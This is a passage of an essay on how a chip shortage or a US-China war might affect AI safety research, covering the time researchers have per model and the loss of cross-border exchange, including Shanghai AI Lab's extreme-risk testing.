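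If a chip shortage slowed AI development, safety researchers could study each leading model for longer. They often have only a few months now before a better one replaces it. They might lose some of this benefit if new factories later opened in several countries at once and progress sped up sharply just before advanced AI arrived.

Losing contact with Chinese researchers would probably do little direct harm to American safety research. Shanghai AI Lab built its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Researchers can also learn a lot from each other's published work without meeting. But wartime secrecy could stop much of that publication. The loss would matter most if the war put China in the lead, because outsiders would then know least about the developers closest to advanced AI.
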